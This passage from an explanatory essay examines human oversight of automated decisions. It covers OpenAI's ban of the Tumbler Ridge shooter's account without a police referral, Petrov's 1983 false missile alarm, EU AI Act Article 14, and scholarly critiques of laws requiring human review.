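Google could ask users for an explanation before closing their accounts. An abuser could invent a medical reason and use the warning to destroy evidence, but Google could reduce that risk by preserving and reporting the files while leaving the user's email and phone service running. An innocent parent would still face an investigation, but could answer the investigator's call.

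### A ban but no call to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators found a ChatGPT account that the company judged to be furthering violence. OpenAI banned the user, but this didn't prevent a later attack. Police say that on 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

Seal (2026), in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. The company decided not to because it saw no credible or imminent planning. Its rule, quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), required "an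 imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

OpenAI explained its strict rule to CityNews by saying that reporting too many people raises privacy concerns and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Whether a visit is justified depends on how likely violence is. Suppose an attack does as much harm as 10,000 unnecessary visits, and a visit has an even chance of preventing it. A referral is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1 in 5,000. But of every 5,000 people referred at exactly that level of risk, 4,999 on average would never have attacked anyone. Police could also become so used to harmless referrals that they stopped taking them seriously, which would lower the chance of preventing an attack.

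Another reason the word "imminent" excludes many dangerous people is that someone can be likely to commit violence within a year without having chosen a day. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, OpenAI described criteria that better account for users who don't discuss a target, method or time. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI says it would refer the same account today. But OpenAI made that judgment knowing about the attack, so it is weak evidence of how the company would handle the next ambiguous account.

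The ban was also easy to get around. OpenAI disclosed in the letter that the user had opened a second account, which the company had only recently discovered. Banning someone reviewers consider dangerous can also make a later warning less likely, because the company can no longer see the person's messages. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting users who return after a ban and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he had not seen a detailed plan.

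British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that at the end of October the company said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. OpenAI gave no breakdown. Outsiders can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing what the police found, and nobody can know whether a referral in 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

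### The false missile alarm of 1983

A human check succeeded on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

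Petrov later said in interviews that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He also distrusted the system because it was new. He therefore had grounds for doubt that didn't come from the satellites, whereas the witness in Detroit had only the video that the software had already used. But Petrov also said he had never been completely sure. The same reasoning would have been wrong during a small but real attack, so one good outcome can't establish how reliable this kind of judgment is.

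A collection of news reports would make human review look far less reliable than it is, because most successful checks never become public. The public learned about Petrov only in the 1990s. When staff in Baltimore County cancel a false alert and everyone heeds the cancellation, there is no arrest, lawsuit or news story. If the lawyer's figure of 12 a day is right, this happens thousands of times a year, while one failure made the news around the world.

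Some failures stay hidden too. A Michigan claimant who paid the penalty without protest would not have appeared in any court case, and a missed attacker who never acts leaves nothing to investigate. Cases are useful for learning how a check can fail, but not for estimating how often it does.

### Laws that require a human check

Lawmakers often respond to such cases by requiring a person to oversee the software. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for systems the law classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the output and stop the system.

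The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from security footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule might not protect someone in Williams's position.

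These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Suppose two people made errors independently and as often as the untrained volunteers in the face-matching experiment. Requiring both to agree would cut the share of the most convincing false matches they accept from 21% to about 4%, but it would also cut the share of true matches they accept from 67% to about 45%. If the same pairs of faces fooled both people, the second person would remove no false matches. Trained staff should accept fewer false matches and more true ones, but the law doesn't set a minimum accuracy for them.

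Ben Green argues that laws of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, because people defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can cite the human reviewer to justify using software that it would otherwise have to reject. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

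The experiments on automation bias and on combining people with AI provide fairly strong evidence for the first objection. The second is harder to test, because that requires knowing which systems governments would have rejected without a promise of human review. Omnilert's response to the Kenwood case fits the pattern Green describes. The company has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. Michigan is a partial counterexample, since it used a badly flawed system for almost two years without needing a human reviewer to justify it.

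Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

Other scholars accept much of the criticism but want to keep people involved. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one reason to include a person. A reviewer may also be there to explain a decision, treat the affected person with dignity or be accountable for the outcome. They want lawmakers to state which of these purposes a reviewer serves and to regulate the person and the software together. A reviewer who rarely corrects the software could still be useful for explaining to someone why they lost their benefits, but this would not justify claiming that the system is accurate.

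In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes treating them as democracies treat officials, by requiring them to give reasons, limiting their terms and subjecting them to outside scrutiny. He also criticises the AI Act for offering little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

These proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and gathering that evidence need not be expensive. For example, Baltimore County could have sent its principals a few test alerts, cancelled them two minutes later, and counted how many principals still tried to call the police.
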